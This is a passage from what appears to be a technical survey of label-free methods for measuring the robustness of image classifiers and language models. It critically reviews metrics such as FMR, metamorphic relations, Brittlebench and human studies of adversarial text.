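| Baidu | 1.097 | 1.029 | 0.931 | 1.134 |
| Luxand | 1.091 | 0.912 | 0.673 | 1.010 |

Every system scored lower on faces with glasses. To check the scores, Li and colleagues ran a black-box attack with 100 queries on DeepFace. Under attack, DeepFace was still correct on 65.8% of faces with glasses and 89.0% of those without, and on 72.6% of young faces and 84.4% of old ones. Both differences are consistent with the scores.

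The generator had no setting for gender in this test, so the labels came from another classifier, FAN. If FAN mislabels a face, a system that classifies it correctly gets 0. Agreement among the six systems doesn't rule this out, since the same wrong labels would lower all their scores. But FAN's error rate would have to be at least 16 percentage points higher on faces with glasses to explain even Baidu's difference, which is the smallest of the six. Glasses probably do make the task harder, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the systems are less accurate, less confident or less robust on those faces.

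The audit gives better evidence about which faces a given system has trouble with than about which system to buy. Inferdo has the lowest score in every group, but this may only be because its confidences are more conservative than Baidu's.

*Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) applies the same formula to models that answer questions about images, and uses a separate model to judge whether each answer is toxic.

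### Other models as judges

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, return to altering images, but check each alteration. Their check relies on a surrogate oracle, a model or group of models whose judgement replaces a human label. The oracle is a majority vote among three pretrained models: CLIP and CoCa, which learned to match pictures with text, and an attack-resistant classifier from RobustBench. The procedure starts with a photograph that already has a correct label:

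1. Encode the photograph with a generator called VQGAN, which can compress an image into a code and decode it again.
2. Use the tested classifier's gradients to change the code slightly in the direction that increases its error, then decode the result.
3. Send the new image to the oracle. If the majority still gives the original label, repeat step 2, for up to 50 rounds. If not, go back to the last accepted image and stop.
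4. Record whether the tested classifier labels the final image correctly.

The metric divides accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on the originals:

FMR = perturbed accuracy / standard accuracy × 100%

An FMR of 100% means that accuracy didn't fall. The table shows results for ResNet-50 and versions of it trained differently. ImageNet-C is a fixed collection of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage.

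| Training of ResNet-50 | Standard accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 39.2% | 30.6% | 40.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.3% | 50.4% | 30.6% | 40.1% |
| Stylised images | 76.2% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 40.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 76.7% | 58.1% | 42.6% | 55.6% |
| Discrete adversarial training | 76.6% | 68.0% | 52.6% | 68.7% |

Training with adversarial noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 11 percentage points but did not change FMR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers may have fitted such methods to the fixed benchmark. FMR can also differ between classifiers with similar accuracy. Swin and ViT, two newer designs, correctly classify 81.7% and 82.4% of the original images, but their FMRs are 67.3% and 48.0%.

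These rankings depend little on the generator. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on seven versions of ResNet-50 with four other generators. The top four versions kept the same order each time, and only the bottom three, which were nearly tied, changed places.

The method isn't suited to black boxes as it stands, because step 2 needs gradients. A tester could use a stand-in classifier, as with NatADiff, but the resulting scores can be very misleading. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, images made against an ordinary classifier gave that classifier an FMR of 57.8% and an attack-resistant classifier an FMR of 96.0%. When Zhang and colleagues made new images against the attack-resistant classifier, its FMR fell to 66.2%. Most of its apparent advantage had come from being tested on images made against a different classifier.

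Even the remaining difference of about 8 points comes largely from dividing by standard accuracy. The ordinary classifier was right on 55.1% of the images made against it, and the attack-resistant one was right on 56.7% of the images made against it. The attack-resistant classifier has a higher FMR mainly because its standard accuracy was lower.

### When the oracle and the classifier share errors

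The oracle can make two kinds of mistake, and both favour classifiers that resemble it. It may reject an altered image that people would still label correctly. The tester then discards the image, so a classifier that also mislabels it is not penalised. The oracle may also accept an image that now shows something else. A classifier that correctly changes its label then loses a point, while one that keeps the old label gains a point.

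Zhang and colleagues found evidence of wrongful rejection when they used CLIP with much larger alterations. CLIP rejected 52% of the altered primate images, and the tested classifier had an FMR of 62% on the rest. With small alterations, where CLIP accepted an altered version of every image, the FMR for primates was only 27%. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training data and suggest that CLIP could recognise only the easier primate images, so its filtering made the test easier for that category.

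Zhang and colleagues recommend small alterations and a vote among several models. Small alterations keep the oracle from rejecting large numbers of images, but its acceptance of every image doesn't prove that people would agree with it. A vote helps if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 10% of images and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%, but if they all fail on the same images, the majority is still wrong on 10%. Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that pretrained models are less biased than a single dataset. They assume that the biases of the models' many training datasets are independent and average out to zero, but datasets gathered from the internet may well lack the same kinds of picture.

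A tested classifier can also belong to the same family as one of the oracle's three voting models, as happened here with ConvNeXt. The tested ConvNeXt's FMR of 55.4% is well below Swin's, so any advantage was not decisive, but a tester should leave close relatives of the candidates out of the vote. The tester could also ask people to label a random sample of accepted and rejected images, to find out how often the vote wrongly accepts or rejects an image.

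### Comparing the assumptions

*ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) attacks 1,000 real, labelled photographs rather than generated images. The attack uses only the predicted class and makes 5,000 queries per photograph. The resulting measure, the half-distortion, is the size of pixel change that halves the classifier's accuracy.

The last column of the table shows the results of the dummy check from the previous section for a program that always gives the same answer with full confidence when there are ten equally common classes.

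| Method | Access to the classifier | Source of labels | Role of the generator | Result for the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | Predicted class | None; assumes that small changes keep the label | Makes variants of an input; also needs an inverter | Highest possible |
| GREAT Score | Confidence in every class; gradients too for the original calibration | Class requested from the generator, or another classifier | Draws the whole test set | 0.13 out of 1.25 |
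| FMR | Gradients | Human labels for the originals, an oracle for the altered images | Alters labelled images | 100%, the highest for any classifier that gains nothing from the changes |
| Half-distortion | Predicted class | Human labels for the originals | None | Infinite, because accuracy never halves |

The dummy can do well even on measures that use labels. It classifies 10% of the originals and 10% of the altered images correctly, so its FMR, the ratio of the two accuracies, is perfect. Its half-distortion is infinite because its accuracy never drops. Its GREAT Score is low, however, because the 90% of images it gets wrong count as zeros. Anyone who uses FMR or half-distortion should therefore also report accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues and Maho and colleagues both do.

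A robustness ranking also depends on whether the attacker can use the model's gradients. Maho and colleagues measured half-distortion both ways, and the two rankings often disagreed. With gradients, an attacker needed larger changes to fool a version of EfficientNet than to fool CSPResNeXt50 (0.19 against 0.13, in average brightness levels per pixel). Without gradients, the order reversed, with 2.37 for EfficientNet and 4.48 for CSPResNeXt50. A customer who expects attackers to have only the public interface can use the black-box ranking, but it may mislead if the model's weights could leak.

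## How are language models compared without labels?

A large language model becomes a classifier when prompted to choose from a fixed set of answers. For the entailment task that Zhao and colleagues used, for example, the answers might be "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

Testers of language models usually make variants of an input with simple rules, such as swapping neighbouring letters, or ask another language model for a paraphrase, rather than searching a latent space. This leaves no latent distance to measure, so they count how often the answer changes. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, 2025) calls one such measure sensitivity. It tracks how a model's predictions change when the tester rephrases the prompt, and it needs no labels.

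Language models also add a new difficulty because they usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates. The same prompt can therefore get different answers, so the answer to a variant may differ from the answer to the original only by chance.

### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers often can't say what a program should output, but they do know how its outputs for related inputs should compare. A program that squares numbers must return the same result for 3 and −3, even if nobody has worked out that the result is 9. Rules of this kind are called metamorphic relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write them as

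Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If two inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, their outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. If the outputs don't, the pair is a violation. In the simplest case, Rᵢ means "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ means "the two answers match".

A violation of the paraphrase relation is a prediction flip. Other relations require the answer to change, for example when the tester adds a negation, so a program that always gives the same answer fails them.

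In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe a fault that their testing tool found in GPT-4o. The model was given a text stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The question was which geological features glaciers form, and the model should answer "unknown" if the text doesn't say. It correctly answered "unknown", but when the tool added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". The tool detected the fault by comparing the two answers, without a label to show which was right.

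### 560,000 tests of three models

For the 2025 study, Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging entailment, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. They used 1,000 inputs per task and ran about 560,000 tests.

Simple code produced the variants for 15 relations, and Hermes 2 produced the rest. For entailment, the tool checked whether the two answers were identical. For free-form answers, it converted both into vectors and counted them as matching if their similarity was above 0.8.

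On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation. The rate ranged from 12% for question answering to 32% for naming relations, and from 0% to 80% across the 36 relations. The inputs came from labelled datasets, so we can also calculate how often each model's original answer was right, and how often a right answer was followed by a violation:

| Model | Violations | Original answer right | Violations when the original was right |
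|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14% | 74% | 14% |
| Llama 3 | 18% | 64% | 17% |
| Hermes 2 | 21% | 64% | 20% |

The last column includes the correctness check that a label-free test leaves out, and the models rank in the same order. Llama 3 and Hermes 2 were equally accurate but had different violation rates, so the test seems to measure more than accuracy here.

The labels also show that the test flagged only about a quarter of the cases where the original answer was wrong. In about 27% of all tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, often because the model made a similar mistake on the variant.

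### False alarms and the ranking

Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand and judged about 62% of them genuine. They give the sample size as 937 in one place in the paper and 967 in another, and their later papers use 937. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points with either number.

The false alarms had several causes. A misspelling rule turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which may no longer be a fair question. Some pairs of answers meant the same thing, but the similarity score didn't reflect it. "Son" and "successor" are both acceptable answers for the relation between Charles I and Charles II, but the tool counted the difference as a violation.

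If 62% of all violations are genuine, the true failure rate is

0.18 × 0.62 ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. This is a rough estimate because the sample was not proportional. Cho and colleagues drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with thousands of violations counted no more than one with a handful. If the share of genuine violations were 50% or 75% in a proportional sample, the true rate would be 9% or 13.5%.

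A ranking can still be right when many violations are false alarms. Let vⱼ be the measured violation rate of model j, gⱼ the genuine rate and a the rate of false alarms:

vⱼ = gⱼ + a

If the false-alarm rate a is the same for every model, it doesn't change the gaps between their violation rates. If 7% of tests gave false alarms, for example, the genuine rates would be 7%, 11% and 14%. If false alarms are instead a fixed share of each model's violations, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same.

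The order can change only if false alarms affect the models unequally. GPT-4 would lose first place to Llama 3 if, for example, 72% of its violations were genuine and fewer than 56% of Llama 3's were. Cho and colleagues found that the share of genuine violations was similar for all three models. They checked about 300 violations per model, enough to notice a gap of 16 percentage points. A gap of about 10 points would be enough to swap Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and that is close to what chance could produce in samples of this size.

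In other comparisons, false alarms will probably be more common for one model than for another. A model that words its answers differently each time will fail the similarity check more often than one that always answers "unknown". If a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, a careful model that notices the change will be given a violation, while a careless one will pass, as with the distorted 3 at the post office.

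In the LLMORPH tool, the model under test writes the paraphrases by default. A comparison of several models should use one model to write all the paraphrases, as Cho and colleagues did in the 2025 study. Otherwise, a model that changes the text only slightly when paraphrasing will have an easier test than the others.

False alarms are less of a problem when a tester compares two versions of the same system. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends running the same relations whenever a company changes its model or prompt, and checking whether the failure rate changes. The false alarms are likely to be similar before and after, though a new model that answers in a different style could still affect them.

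### Answers that vary on their own

One of the 36 relations makes no change at all. The tool sends exactly the same input twice and expects matching answers, but about 10% of these tests failed. The other rates look different next to this baseline:

| Change to the input | Violations |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Capitalisation | 10% |
| Extra spaces | 12% |
| Paraphrase | 17% |
| Keyboard mistakes | 21% |

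Changing the capitalisation caused no more violations than changing nothing, and more than half of the paraphrase violations might have occurred without paraphrasing. The comparison is approximate because the test with no change had a higher proportion of relation-naming tasks, which fail more often. Some of the 10% must also be acceptable answers worded differently.

Cho and colleagues also reran the test behind each of the 99,099 violations nine times. Of these tests, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. From these results, we can estimate that a violation recurs in about 60% of new runs. Cho and colleagues conclude that random variation is not a major concern. That may be true for finding faults, since most violations recur, but random variation matters more when comparing models.

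Suppose a model answers "neutral" 80% of the time and "entailment" 20% of the time, and a paraphrase has no effect on these probabilities. The answers to the original and the paraphrase will still differ with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

A more decisive model that answers "neutral" 98% of the time gives different answers in only about 4% of pairs. The first model therefore looks eight times as sensitive to paraphrasing, although neither is sensitive to it.

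A customer may dislike a model that gives different answers to the same prompt, but a tester measuring the effect of wording has to separate that effect from random variation. The simplest way is to send the original prompt twice as a control, then subtract the rate at which those two answers differ from the rate at which the answers to the original and the variant differ. Many interfaces also let the tester reduce the variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, although some models still vary at that setting.

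### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, build the control into a statistical test. It works on free-form answers as well as on fixed categories, and needs only the text that the model returns:

1. Send the original prompt k times and the perturbed prompt k times, and keep all 2k answers.
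2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a vector intended to represent its meaning. Measure the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.
3. Compare the original answers with one another. The resulting set of similarities, P₀, shows how much the answers vary on their own.
4. Compare every original answer with every answer to the perturbed prompt. Call this set P₁.
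5. Calculate the effect size ω, which measures how much P₀ and P₁ differ.
6. Shuffle the 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate ω. Repeat this B times.

For ω, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

ω = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M), where M = ½ (P₀ + P₁)

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is zero if P₀ and P₁ are identical and has a fixed maximum. The p-value is

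p = (1 + number of shuffles with ω at least as large as observed) / (1 + B)

If the perturbation has no effect, the two sets of answers are interchangeable, and shuffling them should often produce an ω at least as large as the observed one. If only 12 of 999 shuffles do, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. The shuffles reuse existing answers, so the whole test needs 2k queries.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and the other four (comedian, robot from the future, reviewer for a machine-learning conference, and child) to change them. The table shows how many roles had a significant effect on the answers at the 0.05 level.

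| Model | Medical roles with an effect | Other roles with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| SmolLM 135M | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust than larger ones. The results for Gemma 2 support this, but Llama 3.1 8B, one of their smaller models, did as well as GPT-3.5. The effect sizes also can't be read as percentages of change. Two small samples of similarities will differ somewhat even when nothing has changed, which is why the lowest of the 72 values is 0.12 rather than 0. GPT-4's value of 0.27 for "child" was not significant, even though GPT-3.5's smaller value of 0.26 for "robot from the future"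 was.

The test also assumes that the embedding ranks pairs of answers by similarity as people would, so that two pairs people judge equally similar are equally far apart in the embedding. The test would miss a dangerous change if the embedding placed "Start a statin" close to "Do not start a statin". It would also flag a comedian's answer that gave the same medical advice if the embedding were very sensitive to tone.

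Rauba and colleagues repeated the GPT-3.5 experiment with three other embedding models. None of the medical roles had a significant effect with the original embedding, but all eight roles did with each of the other three. They describe the relative pattern as consistent, and "child" does have the largest effect every time. But the eight effect sizes from the original embedding have a rank correlation of only 0.5 with those from Jasper, one of the alternatives. Testers who use this method to compare language models should therefore try several embeddings, much as testers of image classifiers should try several generators.

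Some changes to a prompt should alter the answer, so a low effect size is not always good. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models for heart-disease advice about invented patients. They made control changes, such as a different name, and target changes, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group. A good model changes its answers for the target changes but not for the controls. Phi-3 was best when the customer would tolerate changed answers for at most 1% of control changes, and Mistral 7B was best when the limit was 5%. The tester needs no labelled answers, but does need enough medical knowledge to decide which changes should matter.

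### What the 63% in Brittlebench counts

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined how much small changes in wording affect the rankings that developers publish. They applied 15 kinds of perturbation to six multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as science, logic and mathematics. Some add typos or split words, some put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and others add a persona or paraphrase the question. They tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and six models with downloadable weights.

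Brittlebench uses labels, because it scores each answer as right or wrong. But it shows what the choice of perturbation can do to a ranking. For each question i, let qᵢ be the share of versions that the model answers correctly. The total variance of its scores then has two parts:

total variance = variance of qᵢ across questions + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

The variance across questions reflects their difficulty, and the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) reflects the model's sensitivity to wording. The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that comes from wording. Suppose two models are both right half the time. The first gets half the questions right in every version and the rest wrong in every version, so its brittleness is 0%. The second gets every question right in exactly half its versions, so its brittleness is 100%. Romanou and colleagues report that wording accounts for roughly half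 the variance in most of the six downloadable models and more than about a quarter in the two commercial ones.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single perturbation changes the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. They ranked the six downloadable models on each benchmark before and after a perturbation, and counted a case if the order changed at all. They don't define a "case", but it is apparently one perturbation on one benchmark. In *perturber*, a paper from IBM Research, Tran (2026) describes this result as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which is a much stronger claim.

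Six models have five pairs of neighbours in a ranking, and one swap is enough to change the order. If each pair of neighbours swapped independently, a probability of only 18% per pair would produce a change in 63% of cases:

1 − (1 − 0.18)⁵ ≈ 0.63

Models that are far apart would swap places even less often. The rank correlations also suggest that the rankings changed less than the 63% might imply. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation between the original and perturbed rankings ranged from 0.63 for added blank lines to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. Swapping one pair of neighbours in a ranking of six models gives a correlation of 0.94.

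The order is more stable still when we average over the six benchmarks. These are the published accuracies, in percent, for prompts without worked examples:

| Model | Original | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 54.8 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 | 53.9 | 55.9 |
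| Qwen3 8B | 48.7 | 47.1 | 45.3 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.6 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 47.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 46.7 |

Only padding changes the models' order, and it swaps only the bottom two. A customer choosing by average score would pick the same model in every column, but choosing by a single benchmark would be less safe.

Large reversals in ranking do happen on individual tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen 32B solved 65.1% of the original problems and Llama 3.3 70B solved 53.8%. With padding around the prompt, Qwen fell to 20.5% and Llama to 49.2%.

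The way a tester collects the answers can matter at least as much as the wording of the questions. In another set of scores from Romanou and colleagues for the same six benchmarks, Qwen 32B beats Llama 3.3 70B by 81.5% to 66.4% on the original questions. These scores probably differ from those in the table above because the models could reason before answering, whereas the table's scores come from the probabilities they assigned to each option. A label-free ranking also depends on how the answers are collected, so a tester should query every model the way the customer will use it.

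Accuracy can also hide changes that a label-free test would count. Tran describes a perturbation that swaps easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", on a benchmark of 1,172 science questions. It changed about 50 answers on each model but barely changed any model's accuracy, because new errors roughly offset corrected ones. One model correctly chose wind as the option that is not a form of precipitation, but chose snow when the question began "Which off the following".

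### A language model as the judge of meaning

These tests all assume that the altered prompts mean the same as the originals. Tran describes Perturber, a library of 68 perturbations that testers can apply to their own prompts. To check whether the perturbations preserve meaning, Tran had the language model Llama 3.3 70B judge 313 pairs of original and altered text, three times each at temperature zero. A different model had written the paraphrases.

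A judge might approve pairs only because they look almost identical, so Tran also recorded the edit distance, which measures how many characters changed. Across the perturbations, the edit distance and the judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of −0.37. The judge was more likely to reject heavily altered text, but the amount of change didn't fully determine its verdict.

The judge accepted every pair with changed formatting or padding and 74% of those with word-level changes. Its average acceptance rate across the perturbations intended to preserve meaning was 67%. For comparison, Tran included perturbations that change the content, for example by adding hidden instructions, and the judge accepted about 15% of those. These rates are rough because the test corpus contained only six original texts.

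One published pair shows how such a judge can fail. The original text is "What is the capital of France". A perturbation meant to reorder the task without changing its answer produced a question that begins "Why did the capital of France". The published table cuts off the rest, but the answer to a "why" question is a reason, not the name of a city. The judge still accepted the pair as having the same meaning. If a model answered "Paris" to the original and gave a historical explanation for the variant, both answers would be right, but a flip test would count a failure.

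The result also depends on what the tester asks the judge. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 pairs with typos, missing short words, and merged or split words. They asked it whether the change had removed or altered information needed to reach the same correct answer. GPT-5 found five failures, an acceptance rate of 99.8%, compared with 74% for Tran's word-level changes. The perturbations and texts also differed, but the different question probably explains part of the gap. A clumsy sentence with missing words may seem to mean something slightly different even though its correct answer hasn't changed.

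For a classification test, it makes more sense to check whether the correct answer is still the same. This check might also have caught the pair about France, since "Paris" answers the original question but not the variant.

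## Do people think the perturbed inputs still mean the same?

Asking a language model whether a prompt has kept its meaning is a substitute for asking people, and in both cases the answer depends on how the question is worded. Researchers have shown participants thousands of altered texts and images, but they have asked four different questions about them, and the answers often conflict.

### Four questions

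| Question | What the participant sees | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The altered input alone | Is this review positive or negative? |
| Meaning | The original and the altered input | Do the changes preserve the meaning? |
| Naturalness | The altered input alone | Is this text clear and grammatical? |
| Alteration | Altered inputs mixed with originals | Did a person write this, or did a computer alter it? |

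When a classifier got the original right, a flip is an error if the correct label is still the same. The answer to the label question is the variant's correct label, c(x′), so it settles whether the label has changed.

Asking people whether a perturbed input still means the same is an indirect way to check whether its label has changed, because two texts with the same meaning nearly always have the same label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a rare exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the label. Much more often, the meaning changes but the label doesn't. In the grilling example, the sentence changed its meaning but still contradicted the premise. So the label is probably the same if people think the meaning is, but it may also be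 the same when they think the meaning has changed.

Whether people find a sentence natural or notice that it was altered doesn't show whether its meaning has changed. If a tester changes "The food was good" to "The food was bad", the new sentence is natural, but a classifier should change its answer. If the tester writes "The fo od was good", the alteration is obvious, but the review is still positive. Naturalness and visible alteration matter for other reasons, since an attacker's phishing email fails if it looks suspicious, and a tester may want inputs like those that customers really send.

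### Nine ways to swap words

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people all four questions. They used nine attacks, each of which replaces words in a text until a classifier's prediction changes. The texts had at most 50 words and came from three sentiment datasets, two of film reviews and one of service reviews.

Each participant saw five altered texts mixed with five unaltered ones, but never two versions of the same text. They labelled each text as positive or negative and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared four other altered texts with the originals and rated how well each one kept the original's meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

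| Attack | Answers matching the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (originals) | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
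| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |

Participants disagreed with the dataset label on 28% of the altered texts, but also on 11.2% of the originals. They disagreed on the originals because some reviews are mixed, some dataset labels are doubtful, and some participants are careless. The 11.2% is the baseline, so the alterations account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

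How many labels changed depends on what the alterations did. Suppose they reversed the sentiment of a share s of the texts, and participants misread altered texts as often as originals. Then

0.112 × (1 − s) + 0.888 × s = 0.281

and s is about 22%. Suppose instead that the alterations left a share of the texts so muddled that participants had to guess. Half the guesses would match the original label by luck, so about 44% of the texts would have to be muddled to give the same result. For BAE and CLARE, the same calculations give 43% reversed or 86% muddled.

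The four attacks at the top of the table did not differ significantly from the originals, but this doesn't prove that they preserve the label equally well. The figure for IGA comes from only 88 answers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 93%.

The way an attack chooses words probably explains much of the variation. BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack use a language model to predict which words would fit a gap in the sentence. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a model doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, and "good" and "terrible" fit the same gap in most reviews. TextFooler, Kuleshov and FGA look for synonyms, and people usually gave their texts the original label, but PWWS also looks for synonyms and did worse.

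Answers to the four questions also vary in how closely they agree. Across the nine attacks, the ratings for meaning have a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of matching labels, while the ratings for suspicion of alteration have a correlation of only 0.08. A tester who chose attacks for the least suspicious texts would pick FGA first, which is a good choice, but then BAE, which is one of the two worst.

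One finding on naturalness is probably a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people saw more grammar errors in texts they took for human writing than in texts they suspected were not. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the finding is backwards, and participants suspected 73% of the ungrammatical texts and 45% of the grammatical ones. A reversal would also explain why BERTAttack's texts had the fewest reported errors when people saw them alone but the most new errors when people compared them with the originals.

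The study covers only sentiment classification, where small edits are less likely to change the correct label than in some other tasks. A review often contains several words of praise, so it may stay positive after losing one of them, whereas a single word can decide the answer in an entailment task.

### Stricter limits and fewer flips

Morris and colleagues had already tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an older version of FGA. They showed people an original and an altered review and asked them to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". They proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the threshold for success. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

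For example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in one review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched its label from positive to negative, and most readers would probably do the same.

Some earlier studies asked people how *similar* the original and perturbed texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this question makes the attacks look better than they are, because texts that share nearly all their words look similar even if one changed word reverses the meaning.

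TextFooler fell well short of the threshold for meaning, but people in the later study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave 85.9% of its texts the original label, close to the baseline for unaltered texts. Both results can be true because replacing "ride" with "motorbike" ruins a sentence's meaning but has little effect on whether the review is positive. A tester who discarded every variant that failed the meaning question would lose many valid tests.

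Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits by allowing only closer synonyms, requiring the whole text to stay closer to the original by an automatic measure, and rejecting changes that added grammar errors. Average ratings for meaning on three sentiment datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The table shows how often the attack still changed the prediction of a classifier built on the language model BERT.

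| Dataset | Original limits | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (services) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review (films) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Some of the lost flips were real failures, because strict limits also block some harmless substitutions. But others were false alarms, so a flip rate of 85% clearly can't be taken as the failure rate.

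The limits also determined which attack looked stronger. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but they allowed looser substitutions. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, with rates of 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones. A comparison of classifiers could go wrong in the same way if the tester allowed larger changes for some than for others.

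### What the 90% in Adversarial GLUE counts

Adversarial GLUE is a set of altered texts for five language tasks, including sentiment, entailment and spotting duplicate questions. Wang and colleagues generated candidates with a range of automatic attacks and discarded about 90% of them. In their summary, they say that about 90% either changed the meaning or misled people. The details are less dramatic, because a computer discarded most of the candidates before anyone read them:

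1. The automatic filter removed 60% to 80%, mainly because the text failed to fool two other models or had more than 15% of its words changed.
2. Five people labelled each remaining text. Wang and colleagues discarded 30% to 40% of these because fewer than four people agreed.
3. They discarded another 20% to 30% because people agreed on a label that differed from the original one.

Between 30% and 50% of the texts that people read passed both human checks. This may understate how well the attacks preserve the correct label, because the automatic filter favoured texts that fooled several models at once. If an alteration changes the correct label, several good models will change their answers together, and the filter will keep the text.

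Typos preserved meaning best. TextBugger, an attack that inserts spaces and swaps or replaces letters, had the highest agreement between annotators on the finished benchmark, and more of its flips survived the filtering than those of other attacks. In one of its texts, a wave of migrants is a "hu ge influx", which is obviously an error but still easy to read.

People also accepted some changes that altered the literal meaning. In a question about which strangers "have influenced your life the most", one attack changed "influenced" to "infected". People still judged it a duplicate of a question about who has had the greatest influence, presumably because they guessed what the writer meant.

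### Labels for generated images

Early studies of images mostly asked people which label an image should have. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) set a generator to produce a particular digit and searched its latent space for a version that a classifier got wrong. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each image or answered that it showed no digit, and the majority answer counted.

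Song and colleagues first checked the procedure on real handwritten digits, where 99.6% of majority votes were correct. They then generated 1,000 images of each digit to fool each of two classifiers. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made to fool one classifier and 88.8% of those made to fool the other.

The results behind these averages vary widely by digit. Only 48% and 57% of the intended 1s looked like a 1 to the majority, and about 81% of the intended 7s looked like a 7. For every other digit, the share was between 86% and 97%. A 1 has so few strokes that a small addition may turn it into something else. A tester who relied on the average would trust flips on the digit 1 far too much.

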